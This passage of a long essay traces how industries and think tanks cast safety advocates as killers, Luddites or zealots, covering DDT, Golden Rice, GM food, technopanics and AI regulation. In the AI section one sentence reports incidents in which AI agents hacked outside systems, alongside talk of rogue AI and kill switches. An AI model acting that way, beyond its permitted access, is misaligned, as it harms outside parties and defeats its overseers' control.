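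The industry began its response before *Silent Spring* was published. Velsicol, which made the pesticide chlordane, threatened the publisher with a libel suit, and the National Agricultural Chemical Association spent $25,000 on advertisements, pamphlets, letters to editors and a newspaper insert. These details come from the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, a history from a Munich research centre named after Carson. In TRANSCEND Media Service's *A Desolate World without GMO Crops*, an actor who wrote a play about Carson puts the spending at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Velsicol also warned Audubon magazine that printing extracts might endanger the livelihoods of its staff and their families, according to *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer*. Another chemical company threatened the New Yorker, whose editor replied, "Go ahead and sue,"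 but nobody did.

*Silent Spring* opens with a fable about a town where chemicals have killed the birds. Monsanto, which made pesticides, parodied the fable in "The Desolate Year" and sent the piece to newspapers around the country. It described a nation without pesticides, where insects emerged "genus by genus, species by species" and people starved. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, told CBS television in April 1963 that if people followed Carson's teachings "we would return to the Dark Ages", and insects, diseases and vermin would take over.

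The men and companies who argued this way responded as if Carson had proposed abolishing pesticides, which she had not. In a speech after the book was published, she quoted an editorial observing that critics were refuting "statements that were never made". She also cited a newspaper report on two Pennsylvania farm bureaus that disapproved of the book, although nobody the reporter spoke to there had read it.

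In the early 1960s the deaths that industry predicted were mostly from hunger. The warning about malaria came in 1971 from Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked for American Cyanamid. He made the argument, which later events could test, that a US ban would turn the whole world against DDT, wreck the campaign against malaria and lead to deaths.

### The campaign to blame Carson for malaria

In May 2007, the week of Carson's hundredth birthday, Kazman's think tank, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, launched a website called RachelWasWrong. Its *Rethinking the Rachel Carson Legacy* (2007) said that her opposition to pesticides had led to "millions of preventable deaths in developing countries". Angela Logomasini, who ran the institute's work on risk, conceded that Carson "may have meant well". The site showed photographs of children who had died of malaria since the DDT ban, and Logomasini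 asked readers to remember the children's birthdays as well as Carson's.

The website's home page was harsher, telling readers that millions were suffering from malaria "because one person sounded a false alarm", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Smearing Rachel Carson*. Steven Milloy, by then the "junk science" commentator at Fox News, kept a "Malaria Clock", a running count of malaria deaths since the United States banned DDT in 1972. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* claimed that the ban had killed more people than Hitler, and the line spread online.

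At other times the institute argued more carefully. A Slate article that it reposted as *Rachel Carson Didn’t Kill Millions of Africans* credits it with acknowledging that Carson never called for a ban on pesticides. In this version of the argument, bad publicity did the damage by frightening governments away from DDT. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Fifty Years Later* (2012) said that "limited and targeted uses of DDT could have saved millions of lives", and praised the group Africa Fighting Malaria for promoting such uses.

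Roger Bate and Richard Tren set up Africa Fighting Malaria in South Africa in 2000. In Prospect in 2008, the economist John Quiggin and the computer scientist Tim Lambert called the organisation "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots group, and described Bate as a tobacco lobbyist who wanted to set public health against environmentalism. Bate replied in *DDT works* (Prospect, 2008) that he had never lobbied for tobacco. He had advised Philip Morris on international health for about a month in 1998 and then asked the company to pay for a pro-DDT campaign, but it never answered. He added that Africa Fighting Malaria published a list of its funders and took no money from makers of insecticides, drugs or bed nets.

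Bate's ties to tobacco went further than that reply suggests. British American Tobacco funded a book he published in 1996, which suggested that scientists were exaggerating the danger of secondhand smoke, according to TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*. But Quiggin and Lambert cite no tobacco payment to Africa Fighting Malaria, and cigarette makers had their own reason to dislike DDT because it could contaminate tobacco leaf. When British American Tobacco opposed spraying in Uganda in 2006, Bate's group led the protests against the company. Rampton and Stauber (2000) report in *The Usual Suspects* that the Competitive Enterprise Institute had also taken tobacco money, but they give no amount. This history does not settle whether the DDT ban killed anyone.

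### Why countries stopped spraying DDT

The US ban on DDT exempted its use against disease. The EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists exceptions for public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports. American use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and better products had appeared. Quiggin and Lambert wrote that nobody had ever used the public health exception. Bate corrected them, noting that officials had used DDT several times against plague-carrying fleas in Colorado, New Mexico and Nevada. The correction weakens his own side's case, since it means that officials could still get DDT to fight disease.

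The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, also lets countries make and use DDT against insects that carry diseases such as malaria. Under Annex B, they must register, follow World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines and have no safe, effective and affordable alternative available locally. The treaty does set the goal of "reducing and ultimately eliminating" DDT, and campaigners loosely called this goal a ban.

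Malaria had come back well before either measure. Quiggin and Lambert describe what happened in Sri Lanka, where spraying had cut malaria from millions of cases to 29 by 1964. The government declared victory and stopped spraying. It started again after half a million cases in 1968 and 1969, but farmers had used so much DDT on crops that mosquitoes had evolved resistance. In the mid-1970s the country had to switch to another insecticide. The WHO gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969, three years before the US ban. Its spraying programme had never extended to sub-Saharan Africa, where the disease was worst.

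Specialists who worked on malaria at the time give other reasons for the retreat. The journalist Ezra Klein cites Socrates Litsios, a retired WHO scientist, who recalled that the programme had oversold eradication and that Congress had tired of paying for it. Clive Shiff thought the US ban had no effect on malaria programmes in southern Africa, where he was working. Klein also concludes that malaria deaths fell, because the disease caused 18 percent of African deaths before 1960 and 12 percent between 1960 and 1989. That doesn't follow, because a disease's share of deaths can fall while the number of people it kills rises.

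A narrower complaint does hold up, which is that some donors and environmental groups pushed to replace DDT or phase it out. Quiggin and Lambert themselves quote a WHO official, Allan Schapira, who said that donors had sometimes insisted on a different insecticide even where a government wanted DDT and the evidence favoured it. Tina Rosenberg of the New York Times was not part of the think tanks' campaign. In 2004, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *DDT to the Rescue*, she argued that DDT was the best single weapon against malaria and that America should help poor countries use it. During the treaty talks, the World Wide Fund for Nature wanted a fixed date for phasing out DDT. Bate recalls that several environmental groups demanded a total ban by 2007, and that the more responsible ones backed down after several hundred malaria scientists protested.

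The scientists were right to protest. Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues report in *DDT*, a 2025 review of the phase-out, that India, South Africa and Zimbabwe were still spraying in 2023, sixteen years after the end date those groups had wanted. South Africa said it still needed DDT because good alternatives cost more and were harder to buy. But the review also supports Carson's warning about resistance, which was a major reason world use fell by 94 percent between 2008 and 2023. Ethiopia, once a large user, switched to another insecticide in 2009 after its main malaria mosquito became resistant.

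Donors who refused to pay for DDT where it was the best option may well have cost lives. Bate wrote that it was "impossible to know how many", but added that it must be millions. Milloy avoided estimating the number by having his clock count every malaria death, including those in places that DDT programmes had never reached and those that DDT could not have prevented because the mosquitoes were resistant. The charge was false when made against Carson, who wanted people to use less DDT on crops partly so that it would keep working against disease.

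### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a harder case for risk advocates. Scientists engineered it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. By a common estimate, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, many in countries where poor families eat little but rice. One familiar objection to genetically modified (GM) crops, that they enrich big companies, hardly applies. Syngenta, the Swiss company that helped develop the rice, handed its financial interests to a non-profit, according to Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*.

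Greenpeace campaigned against the crop for years, and warned in 2012 that growing it on a large scale could make malnutrition worse. *Nobel winners slam Greenpeace on GMO crops* (2016) reported that 108 Nobel laureates, about a third of those alive, signed an open letter in June 2016 accusing Greenpeace of misrepresenting the risks and benefits of GM crops. The letter, on the website Support Precision Agriculture, ended with the question of how many poor people must die "before we consider this a 'crime against humanity'". The libertarian magazine Reason put "Killing Poor Children" in its headline. Seven years later, one of the laureates, Richard Roberts, told an audience in Germany that Greenpeace was "literally killing people", according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelist* (2023).

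Greenpeace answered that it could not be blocking a crop that had "failed as a solution", and EcoWatch took the headline of *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates* from that reply. Robinson (2016) objected in *Golden Rice Dreams*, an article for the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, that the rice was still years from being ready. Lomborg had already called such criticism self-fulfilling, citing the rice's co-inventor Ingo Potrykus, who blamed the delay almost entirely on relentless opposition to GM food.

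Potrykus's "almost entirely" is too strong. The first version of the rice, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene. Researchers at Syngenta didn't report a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005, and breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that farmers would want to plant. Opposition made testing slower and more expensive, but it can't account for the years scientists needed to make the rice work.

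The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published the best-known estimate of the harm from delaying Golden Rice in 2014. They modelled a government that can either approve the rice now or wait for more information. Since approval is hard to undo, a sensible government waits until the expected benefits exceed the costs by a comfortable margin. India had not approved the rice, so they worked backwards to find how high the costs must have seemed for waiting to make sense. They arrived at a figure of at least $199 million a year for a decade, which they treated as a measure of the opposition's power. They also calculated that India lost about 1.4 million life years to the delay over the same decade, counting years of healthy life lost to illness and blindness as well as to early death.

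The calculation treats Golden Rice as available from the early 2000s. If it was not ready then, no change in Indian policy could have prevented much of the loss, because the science was unfinished. The $199 million is also a residual, the amount needed to make the model fit India's inaction. Some of it may reflect pressure from campaigners, but a slow bureaucracy or real doubts about whether people would eat yellow rice would produce the same number. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered their critics and maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

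Others repeated the estimate with more certainty. David Ropeik, a writer on risk, argued in Scientific American that opponents should be held to account for 1,424,000 lost life years, a figure far more precise than the method could support. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, published much the same text under the title *The Human Toll of Anti-GMO Hysteria*.

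Events in the Philippines have since given the charge more force. The country registered a variety of Golden Rice in 2022, so nobody could still say it was not ready. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the rice's commercial growing permit and halted work on an eggplant engineered to resist a major insect pest. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects on the environment, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Greenpeace welcomed the ruling as a win for farmers. In *More national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed* (2024), the national science academy, NAST PHL, objected that the delay was unnecessary. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety, appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025.

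Under the Rio Declaration, a lack of certainty does not excuse a failure to protect the environment. The Philippine court used a lack of certainty to stop a crop that regulators had already examined, a standard that no crop could meet, including conventional ones. Philip Morris's fixed threshold for relative risk was a similar demand, but for proof of harm rather than proof of safety. Opponents clearly delayed the crop in this case, but the effect on deaths is still uncertain because vitamin supplements and better diets also prevent deficiency.

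The industry has been making its own case to the judges. In September 2025, while the Supreme Court was considering Golden Rice, the pro-biotechnology group ISAAA and the seed and pesticide company Bayer held a workshop at which judicial, academic and regulatory leaders called for a "calibrated" use of the precautionary principle. A year later, ISAAA and the trade body CropLife Philippines hosted members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, for two days of talks and a visit to a seed plant, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Calibrated precaution is reasonable to ask for, but companies with an interest in the outcome should not be teaching it to the judges.

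### The evidence on GM food

The think tanks were closer than Greenpeace to the scientific consensus on whether GM food is safe to eat. A May 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence of risks to human health, as the Science Media Centre's *Nobels’ challenge Greenpeace over GM* notes. The academies' committee went through about 900 publications. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it. The committee found no pattern suggesting that GM food caused disease.

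The committee was less enthusiastic than the crops' promoters. It acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. It reported that weeds resistant to the herbicide glyphosate had become a major problem for farmers, and it found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster than before. The laureates therefore had good evidence for what they wrote about safety, but less for their implication that the crops would rescue the poor.

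Some of the industry's defenders behaved badly even though they were right about safety. Monsanto gave undisclosed help to academics and writers who defended its products, and fake personas attacked a study of GM maize online. The Hudson Institute, a think tank whose funders included Monsanto, DuPont and Cargill, employed Dennis Avery, who told the press that people who ate organic food were eight times as likely to be infected with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Avery attributed the figure to the federal disease agency, which took the unusual step of publicly denying it, as Rampton and Stauber recount. Anyone who judged the safety of GM food by its defenders' conduct or funding would have reached the wrong conclusion.

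### AI and the accusation of murder

Marc Andreessen applied the charge to AI in October 2023 in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It argues that AI will save lives by finding cures and preventing car crashes and pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". It calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people stopped that AI from existing, and it calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". Andreessen's firm stands to profit if governments don't restrict AI companies.

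The argument deserves an answer whoever makes it. If slowing AI delays a cure for a common cancer by a year, the people who die in that year are as real as the victims of a faulty product. But "murder" is the wrong word, because murderers intend to kill, and people who ask for safety tests are trying to prevent deaths. The manifesto also treats AI as a single thing that can only be sped up or slowed down. Requiring a licence for the most powerful general-purpose models need not delay a program that reads X-rays, just as the US ban on DDT in farming still allowed its use against disease. It is harder to regulate the two separately if general-purpose models find the cures, as many developers expect.

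Those who worry about catastrophe reply that a society that waits too long for a useful technology loses lives during the delay but then gets the benefits, whereas if a technology kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts all the people who might live in the future and concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

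The reply holds even if only people now alive are counted. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a year's delay would make it less likely to kill all eight billion people now alive. On average, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered that probability by more than one in 8,000 (one million divided by eight billion). If AI could prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year, the delay would have to lower the probability by more than 0.75 percentage points.

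These sums make the losses from delay look small, but they assume that waiting reduces the danger. It might not, if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, or if nobody uses the time to make the systems safer. The probabilities are guesses, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to speculative estimates applies here too. Andreessen's side has the same problem, because nobody knows how many lives a future AI system would save or how much sooner it would arrive without regulation. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to explain how developers would use the extra time to lower the risk. The charge that delay is murder needs similar detail about which treatments would be held up and for how long.

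## The charge that critics fear progress

Opponents of a proposed rule can argue that it would do more harm than good, a claim that figures on compliance costs, accidents and abandoned products can support or refute. They can also argue that the rule's supporters fear progress, and call them Luddites, enemies of innovation or victims of a moral panic, meaning alarm out of all proportion to the threat. Opponents can make this charge without figures because it attributes the supporters' warnings to temperament.

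The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a 2016 post on a computing magazine's blog, points out that they did not object to all new technology. They attacked machines that realistically threatened to put them out of work. Mechanisation eventually made Britain richer, but many skilled workers lost their livelihoods first.

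### Jeremy Rifkin and biotechnology

Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist with no real scientific training, spent the 1980s trying to slow genetic engineering with lawsuits, petitions and lectures. His opponents called him a kook and "a menace to scientific progress", according to *Biotechnology's gadfly*, a 1986 profile in The Christian Science Monitor. He wanted a moratorium on most genetic experiments until scientists had a way to assess the risks and someone had worked out who would insure against accidents.

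Most of the attacks on Rifkin came from scientists, not think tanks. Time's *The Most Hated Man in Science* reports that many of them considered him a Luddite. The geneticist Norton Zinder called him a "fool" and a "demagogue", and the Harvard biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote of one of his books, "I don't think I have ever read a shoddier work." Some of his critics also had commercial interests. Krimsky (1998) wrote in *All aboard the biotech express* that the leading figures in a new alliance of universities and industry maligned Rifkin more than any other sceptic.

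Rifkin's best-known lawsuit concerned bacteria that Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at Berkeley, had altered to protect crops from frost. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health approved a test on a small plot of potatoes, which would have been the first outdoor release of genetically altered bacteria. Rifkin sued, arguing that nobody had fully considered the effects on the environment, and the courts agreed. The test was delayed for three years while three federal agencies drew up rules for moving such products from the laboratory to the field. Rifkin also warned that widespread use of the bacteria could disrupt rainfall. When a field test finally took place in 1987, the bacteria proved harmless, as Lindow had predicted.

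Rifkin was right that the government had skipped a step but, as far as a test in one field could show, wrong about the bacteria. Whether he was a Luddite is irrelevant to both points. Farmers probably lost little from the delay, since Krimsky lists the bacterium as one of three early genetically engineered farm products that had failed or were failing by 1998.

The charge had some basis in Rifkin's case. His own organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, advertised him in *Declaration of a Heretic* as the man saying "No" to "the scientific world view and the Age of Progress". Yet W. French Anderson, a gene therapy researcher whom Rifkin had targeted, told Time that in private he and Rifkin agreed "almost exactly". He added that nothing happened in technology regulation without a catastrophe or the threat of one, and that Rifkin was always threatening one. If that is how regulation works,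 advocates have a reason to exaggerate. Krimsky thought that many of Rifkin's early predictions had held up, but that Rifkin sometimes overdramatised the power of biotechnology.

### Technopanics and permissionless innovation

Free-market writers on internet policy turned the charge into a theory. Adam Thierer wrote its best-known statement, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), while he was a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. He defines a technopanic as an "intense public, political, and academic response" to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He argues that every technopanic depends on threat inflation, a term from foreign policy studies for when elites make a threat seem larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify.

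Thierer borrows the philosopher Douglas Walton's three-step outline of the typical argument: something frightening could happen, it will happen if you do a certain thing, so you should not do it. In 2006, for example, politicians warned that sexual predators were everywhere online and could reach children through MySpace, and argued that the government should therefore restrict children's access to social networks. Thierer tests such arguments by asking whether the evidence links the technology to the harm, whether something else could explain the harm, whether everyone reacts the same way, and whether a milder remedy than a ban would work.

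His examples are well chosen. In 1995 Time magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on a study claiming that 83.5 percent of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted it, and Congress soon passed a law against indecent material online. In 2006, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted for a bill that would have kept social networks out of schools and libraries, but the Senate never passed it. In 2011 an Illinois security centre reported a cyberattack from Russia on a water utility where a pump had failed. Investigators found that a contractor had logged in while travelling in Russia and that the pump had simply broken down.

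But Thierer is wrong to treat this form of argument as a logical fallacy. "Lung cancer is terrible, smoking may give it to you, so don't smoke" follows the same three steps and is a good argument because its premises are true. One piece of his MySpace evidence is also weak. He cites a federal study that found 115 kidnappings of the kind parents most fear, by complete strangers, among an estimated 150,200 abductions of children. The study came out in 2002, a year before MySpace launched, so it could show that such kidnappings were rare but not how social networks affected the risk.

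In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they arise unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm is coming. He blames a "precautionary mindset" for holding innovation back. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, cites that phrase in arguing that, more often than not, "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification."

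For most software, permissionless innovation is good advice, because a company can withdraw a bad feature and compensate its users. Thierer's exception for compelling cases is meant to cover irreversible harm, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

### The privacy panic cycle

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technology and productivity, thought such panics followed a regular course. In ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn say that privacy advocates make "outsized claims" about a new product, and the news media carry these to the public and policymakers. People then get used to the product and move on. *Panic in Privacy City*, a summary of the report by New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, explains Castro and McQuinn's argument that society is ready to panic about the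 next product because nobody remembers that the warnings were wrong.

ITIF says these panics do real harm. Seven out of ten consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a wearable display that Google later discontinued. American officials delayed smart electricity meters and electronic identity cards, partly because privacy advocates objected.

ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) gives Kodak's portable camera of 1888 as an early example of a fear that faded. Hardly anyone wants to ban cameras today, but the law changed in the meantime. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained of "instantaneous photographs" when they argued for a legal right to privacy, and in 1903 New York made it illegal to use someone's picture in advertising without written consent. The fear may have faded partly because legislators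 acted on it.

The fear about connected cars, which send data to their makers, proved justified. Thierer's post on the ITIF report, *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (Technology Liberation Front, 2015), lists them among the panics of the day, along with facial recognition and behavioural advertising. Earlier that year Senator Edward Markey had warned that carmakers were collecting people's driving histories and passing them to other companies. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of tracking drivers' locations, sometimes every three seconds, and selling the data without their informed consent. The commission said insurers had used such data to set rates and refuse cover. General Motors accepted a five-year ban on giving the data to consumer reporting agencies.

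Under ITIF's scheme, connected cars could still count as a panic that passed, because people kept buying them. But people also bought cigarettes for decades, so widespread use doesn't show that a product is harmless. Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a post on a Canadian legal blog, accepts that people overrate new risks and proposes comparing each one with the risks of existing technology. This takes more work than predicting that fears will fade, but it can distinguish unfounded fears, like those about the camera, from justified ones, like those about connected cars, before the harm is done.

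### The Luddite Award

ITIF extended the charge to AI in December 2015, when it published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, which would go to whoever had done most to "smash the engines of innovation". It described "neo-Luddites" as people who want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change" (ITIF, 2015). The nominees included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against autonomous weapons, states that limited automatic licence plate readers, and a group that opposed genetically modified food.

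In January 2016 ITIF announced that AI alarmists had won its Luddite Award with 27 percent of a public vote, and named Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among them. Its president, Robert Atkinson, undercut the award in the same announcement. When asked whether ITIF thought either man was personally a Luddite, he answered, "No, of course not." Bolton (2016) noted in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that Musk had recently helped create OpenAI, then a non-profit, to develop AI that would benefit humanity.

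Atkinson's main complaint was that talk of doom "spooks policymakers and the public" and would probably erode support for AI research. He gave no reason to think the danger was unreal, beyond comparing it to science fiction. If the warnings deterred investors, the effect is hard to see. By 2026 President Trump was describing AI as an industry that spends trillions of dollars (Fortune, 2026).

The post on ACM Ubiquity objected that ITIF was using a label to avoid an argument. It agreed that some alarms, such as those about vaccines, are bogus, but said the honest response was to point out the errors. It also suggested that ITIF wanted to please the handful of technology companies that provided most of its money, though it gave no figures.

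ITIF's *Our Supporters* names about 60 donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, nearly all of them companies or trade associations. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The list omits the amounts and covers recent donors rather than those of 2015. ITIF also gets some money from foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020), for example, records a grant of $100,000 over two years. Most of ITIF's corporate donors would gain from light regulation, but the list also includes Anthropic, whose own researchers warn of catastrophe, and Musk's company SpaceX.

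By 2026, ITIF was arguing mainly about rules. In September, it opposed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Castro, by then ITIF's president, said many of the most dire risks "remain speculative", but he also said advanced AI raised "real questions" and testing and security work should continue (ITIF 2026). Anyone can dispute this position on its merits, because it compares the benefits of future AI with the evidence of danger.

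Publications from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation also take the risks more seriously than the award did. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) discusses how lawmakers should define models that could cause mass casualties and warns that a definition can be too narrow as well as too broad. *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) starts from recent incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems.

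Castro was also responding to people who could hardly be called Luddites. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) opens with a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, that the people building advanced AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, agreed and estimated the danger at more than 10 percent. Both men could be wrong, but they had chosen to work at a company that builds advanced AI.

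Other think tanks kept the older frame. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) reused Thierer's 2013 definition and called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for panics about AI. In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) says fears about jobs are "usually misplaced", because farm machinery did not cause widespread unemployment. The farm example is good evidence that economies can create new work, but weaker evidence about AI if AI systems can learn the new jobs too. It also provides little evidence about what happens to the workers who lose the old jobs.

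An article on the Genetic Literacy Project website claims that "the tech apocalypse never arrives". If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to write that, so the claim's record so far can't show that it will stay true. Past false alarms are still a reason to ask for evidence, and some writers think the two sides now agree more on what to ask for. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, argues that the division between "accelerationists" and "doomers" is collapsing, and that this is overdue.

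### The claim that limits help a rival country

Companies can also present their critics as enemies of progress by arguing that limits at home will let a foreign rival win. Facebook founded the American Edge Project, a 501(c)(4) group, in late 2019 with a single $4 million donation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*, which cites the Washington Post. Facebook was apparently the only donor, which it did not disclose when it said publicly that it was "contributing to" the group.

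Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* describes what American Edge did next. The project criticizes big technology companies and has received money from a foundation backed by the financier George Soros, according to Newsio. In 2020 American Edge paid eight of its member groups between $7,500 and $25,000 each. The largest grant went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, which published a 21-page paper arguing that America would lose its place as the leading world power if its technology sector faltered. The paper disclosed the funding on its last page.

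American Edge also paid for polls. In one, 81 percent of voters said it was dangerous for the United States to fall behind in technology. Two former national security officials on the group's advisory board cited that result in an article. A voter could agree and still want to break up Facebook. When a House committee approved six antitrust bills in June 2021, American Edge listed "five ways" the bills would let China win. In a television ad that August, the group showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia and asked, "Who will lead the future – America or someone else?"

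These ads make the same three-step argument that Thierer criticised: rule by a hostile power is frightening, new laws will bring it closer, and so Congress should not pass them. His four questions are just as useful here, starting with whether any evidence connects the bills to the harm. A defender of Facebook could reply that only very large companies can afford the research that keeps America ahead, which is a serious argument about antitrust policy but has little to do with North Korea.

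American Edge turned to AI in 2024. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found that the group ran more than 150 ads between February and June, at a cost of $150,000 to $190,000. One called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", but the ads did not identify the bills. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had given American Edge $38 million over the group's first two fiscal years. Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, replied that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to overtake the United States in technology and that "it matters greatly which country builds the future". China's ambition is real, but Kelly did not explain how any particular AI rule would help China.

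Since then the argument has become central to AI policy. In September 2025 Meta announced a super PAC to fight state AI bills that it said could hurt America in the race with China, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills*. President Trump gave the same reason for an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Critics in both parties told Fortune that stopping the states would be a gift to the AI companies. The Consumer Federation of America, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, found that very few of the 1,065 state AI bills in a database of those active in 2025 became law. The burden is therefore smaller than the number of bills suggests, although one strict law in a large state could still affect the whole industry.

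The rivalry matters because advanced AI could help a government break into computer networks, design weapons and run a more productive economy, and a country that fell far behind might struggle to defend itself. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued, the world would still face the dangers of advanced AI, and the United States would have less say in how to handle them. ITIF used this argument against the Sanders and Casar bill. Even some advocates of AI safety accept part of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* urges the United States to "stay ahead in the race". A country with a comfortable lead can also use some of that lead to test its systems.

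The strength of the argument that a rule would let China win depends on the rule. A ban that only one country adopts gives up any lead, however long. A duty to report serious incidents might delay a developer by a few days, which would matter only if its lead were almost that short. Anyone who makes this argument should therefore estimate how long the rule would delay American developers and how far ahead they are. They should also account for the rules that Chinese companies face, because China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023.

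Some rules might even help a country compete. A serious accident, for example, could set American AI back further than the safety tests that would have prevented it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, treats risk management as a core part of a competitive AI strategy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific progress, recommends transparency rules for AI developers along with better intelligence on foreign AI.

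A speaker's other positions can help show whether security is the real concern. American Edge used the China argument against antitrust bills in 2021 and against unnamed AI rules in 2024, which suggests that it would have opposed regulating Meta whatever China was doing. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are a better test, because they are meant to slow China directly but cost American companies sales. ITIF's *Artificial Intelligence* page summarises a November 2026 article that opposes sweeping new limits on the grounds that they could weaken American chipmakers and benefit Chinese ones. That may well be right, but Nvidia is one of ITIF's donors, and ITIF's opposition to both the ban and the chip limits suits American companies, so neither position shows whether security or commerce comes first.

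A company would give much better evidence of sincerity by supporting a measure that slowed China and reduced its own profits. Whether the argument is correct is a separate question. Intelligence analysts with no stake in AI companies could help answer it, as could checking whether developers slowed down or left the state after it passed an AI law.

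## The charge that advocates are zealots

Calling people zealots implies that no evidence could change their minds, so there is no point in answering them, whereas calling them Luddites implies that they are afraid. Speakers often mix this personal charge with the argument that governments have no business protecting adults from their own choices. Many people with no connection to any industry believe that argument, and it deserves an answer whether or not the advocates are fanatics. Companies have also used the charge as a tactic, planning to isolate some critics as extremists while making deals with the rest.

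### The argument from liberty

John Stuart Mill gave the argument its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He thought adults usually know their own circumstances and tastes better than officials do, and that people develop judgement by making choices, including bad ones. A smoker who understands the risk and still prefers smoking to a longer life may be choosing sensibly by her own standards. Critics who complain of a "nanny state" mean that the government treats such a person as a child.

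Mill's principle permits more regulation than his admirers sometimes suggest. He accepted that the state could require warning labels on poisons, because buyers would want to know what they were buying. He was more suspicious of a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get, which he thought differed only in degree from a ban. Applied to cigarettes, his view supports health warnings and counts against punitive taxes. It also allows workplace smoking bans if the smoke harms other people. Proctor writes in *On playing the Nazi card* that cigarette companies answered research on secondhand smoke with propaganda that presented smoking as a form of free speech and included free copies of the US Bill of Rights. Proctor, a historian at Stanford, has testified for people suing tobacco companies.

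Addiction complicates the argument, because a smoker who wants to stop and can't is not simply doing as she likes. When New Zealand planned to cut the nicotine in cigarettes drastically, Japan Tobacco International objected that this amounted to prohibition, which it said had not worked in the past. *Looking back and planning ahead*, a 2025 paper on tobacco policy there, answers that "addiction removes choice". That goes too far, since millions of people have quit, but addiction does weaken choice, and most smokers start before they are adults. Still, the company had a point in calling the cut prohibition, because cigarettes with almost no nicotine would not give smokers what they buy cigarettes for. Supporters would do better to defend the cut as a kind of prohibition than to object to the word.

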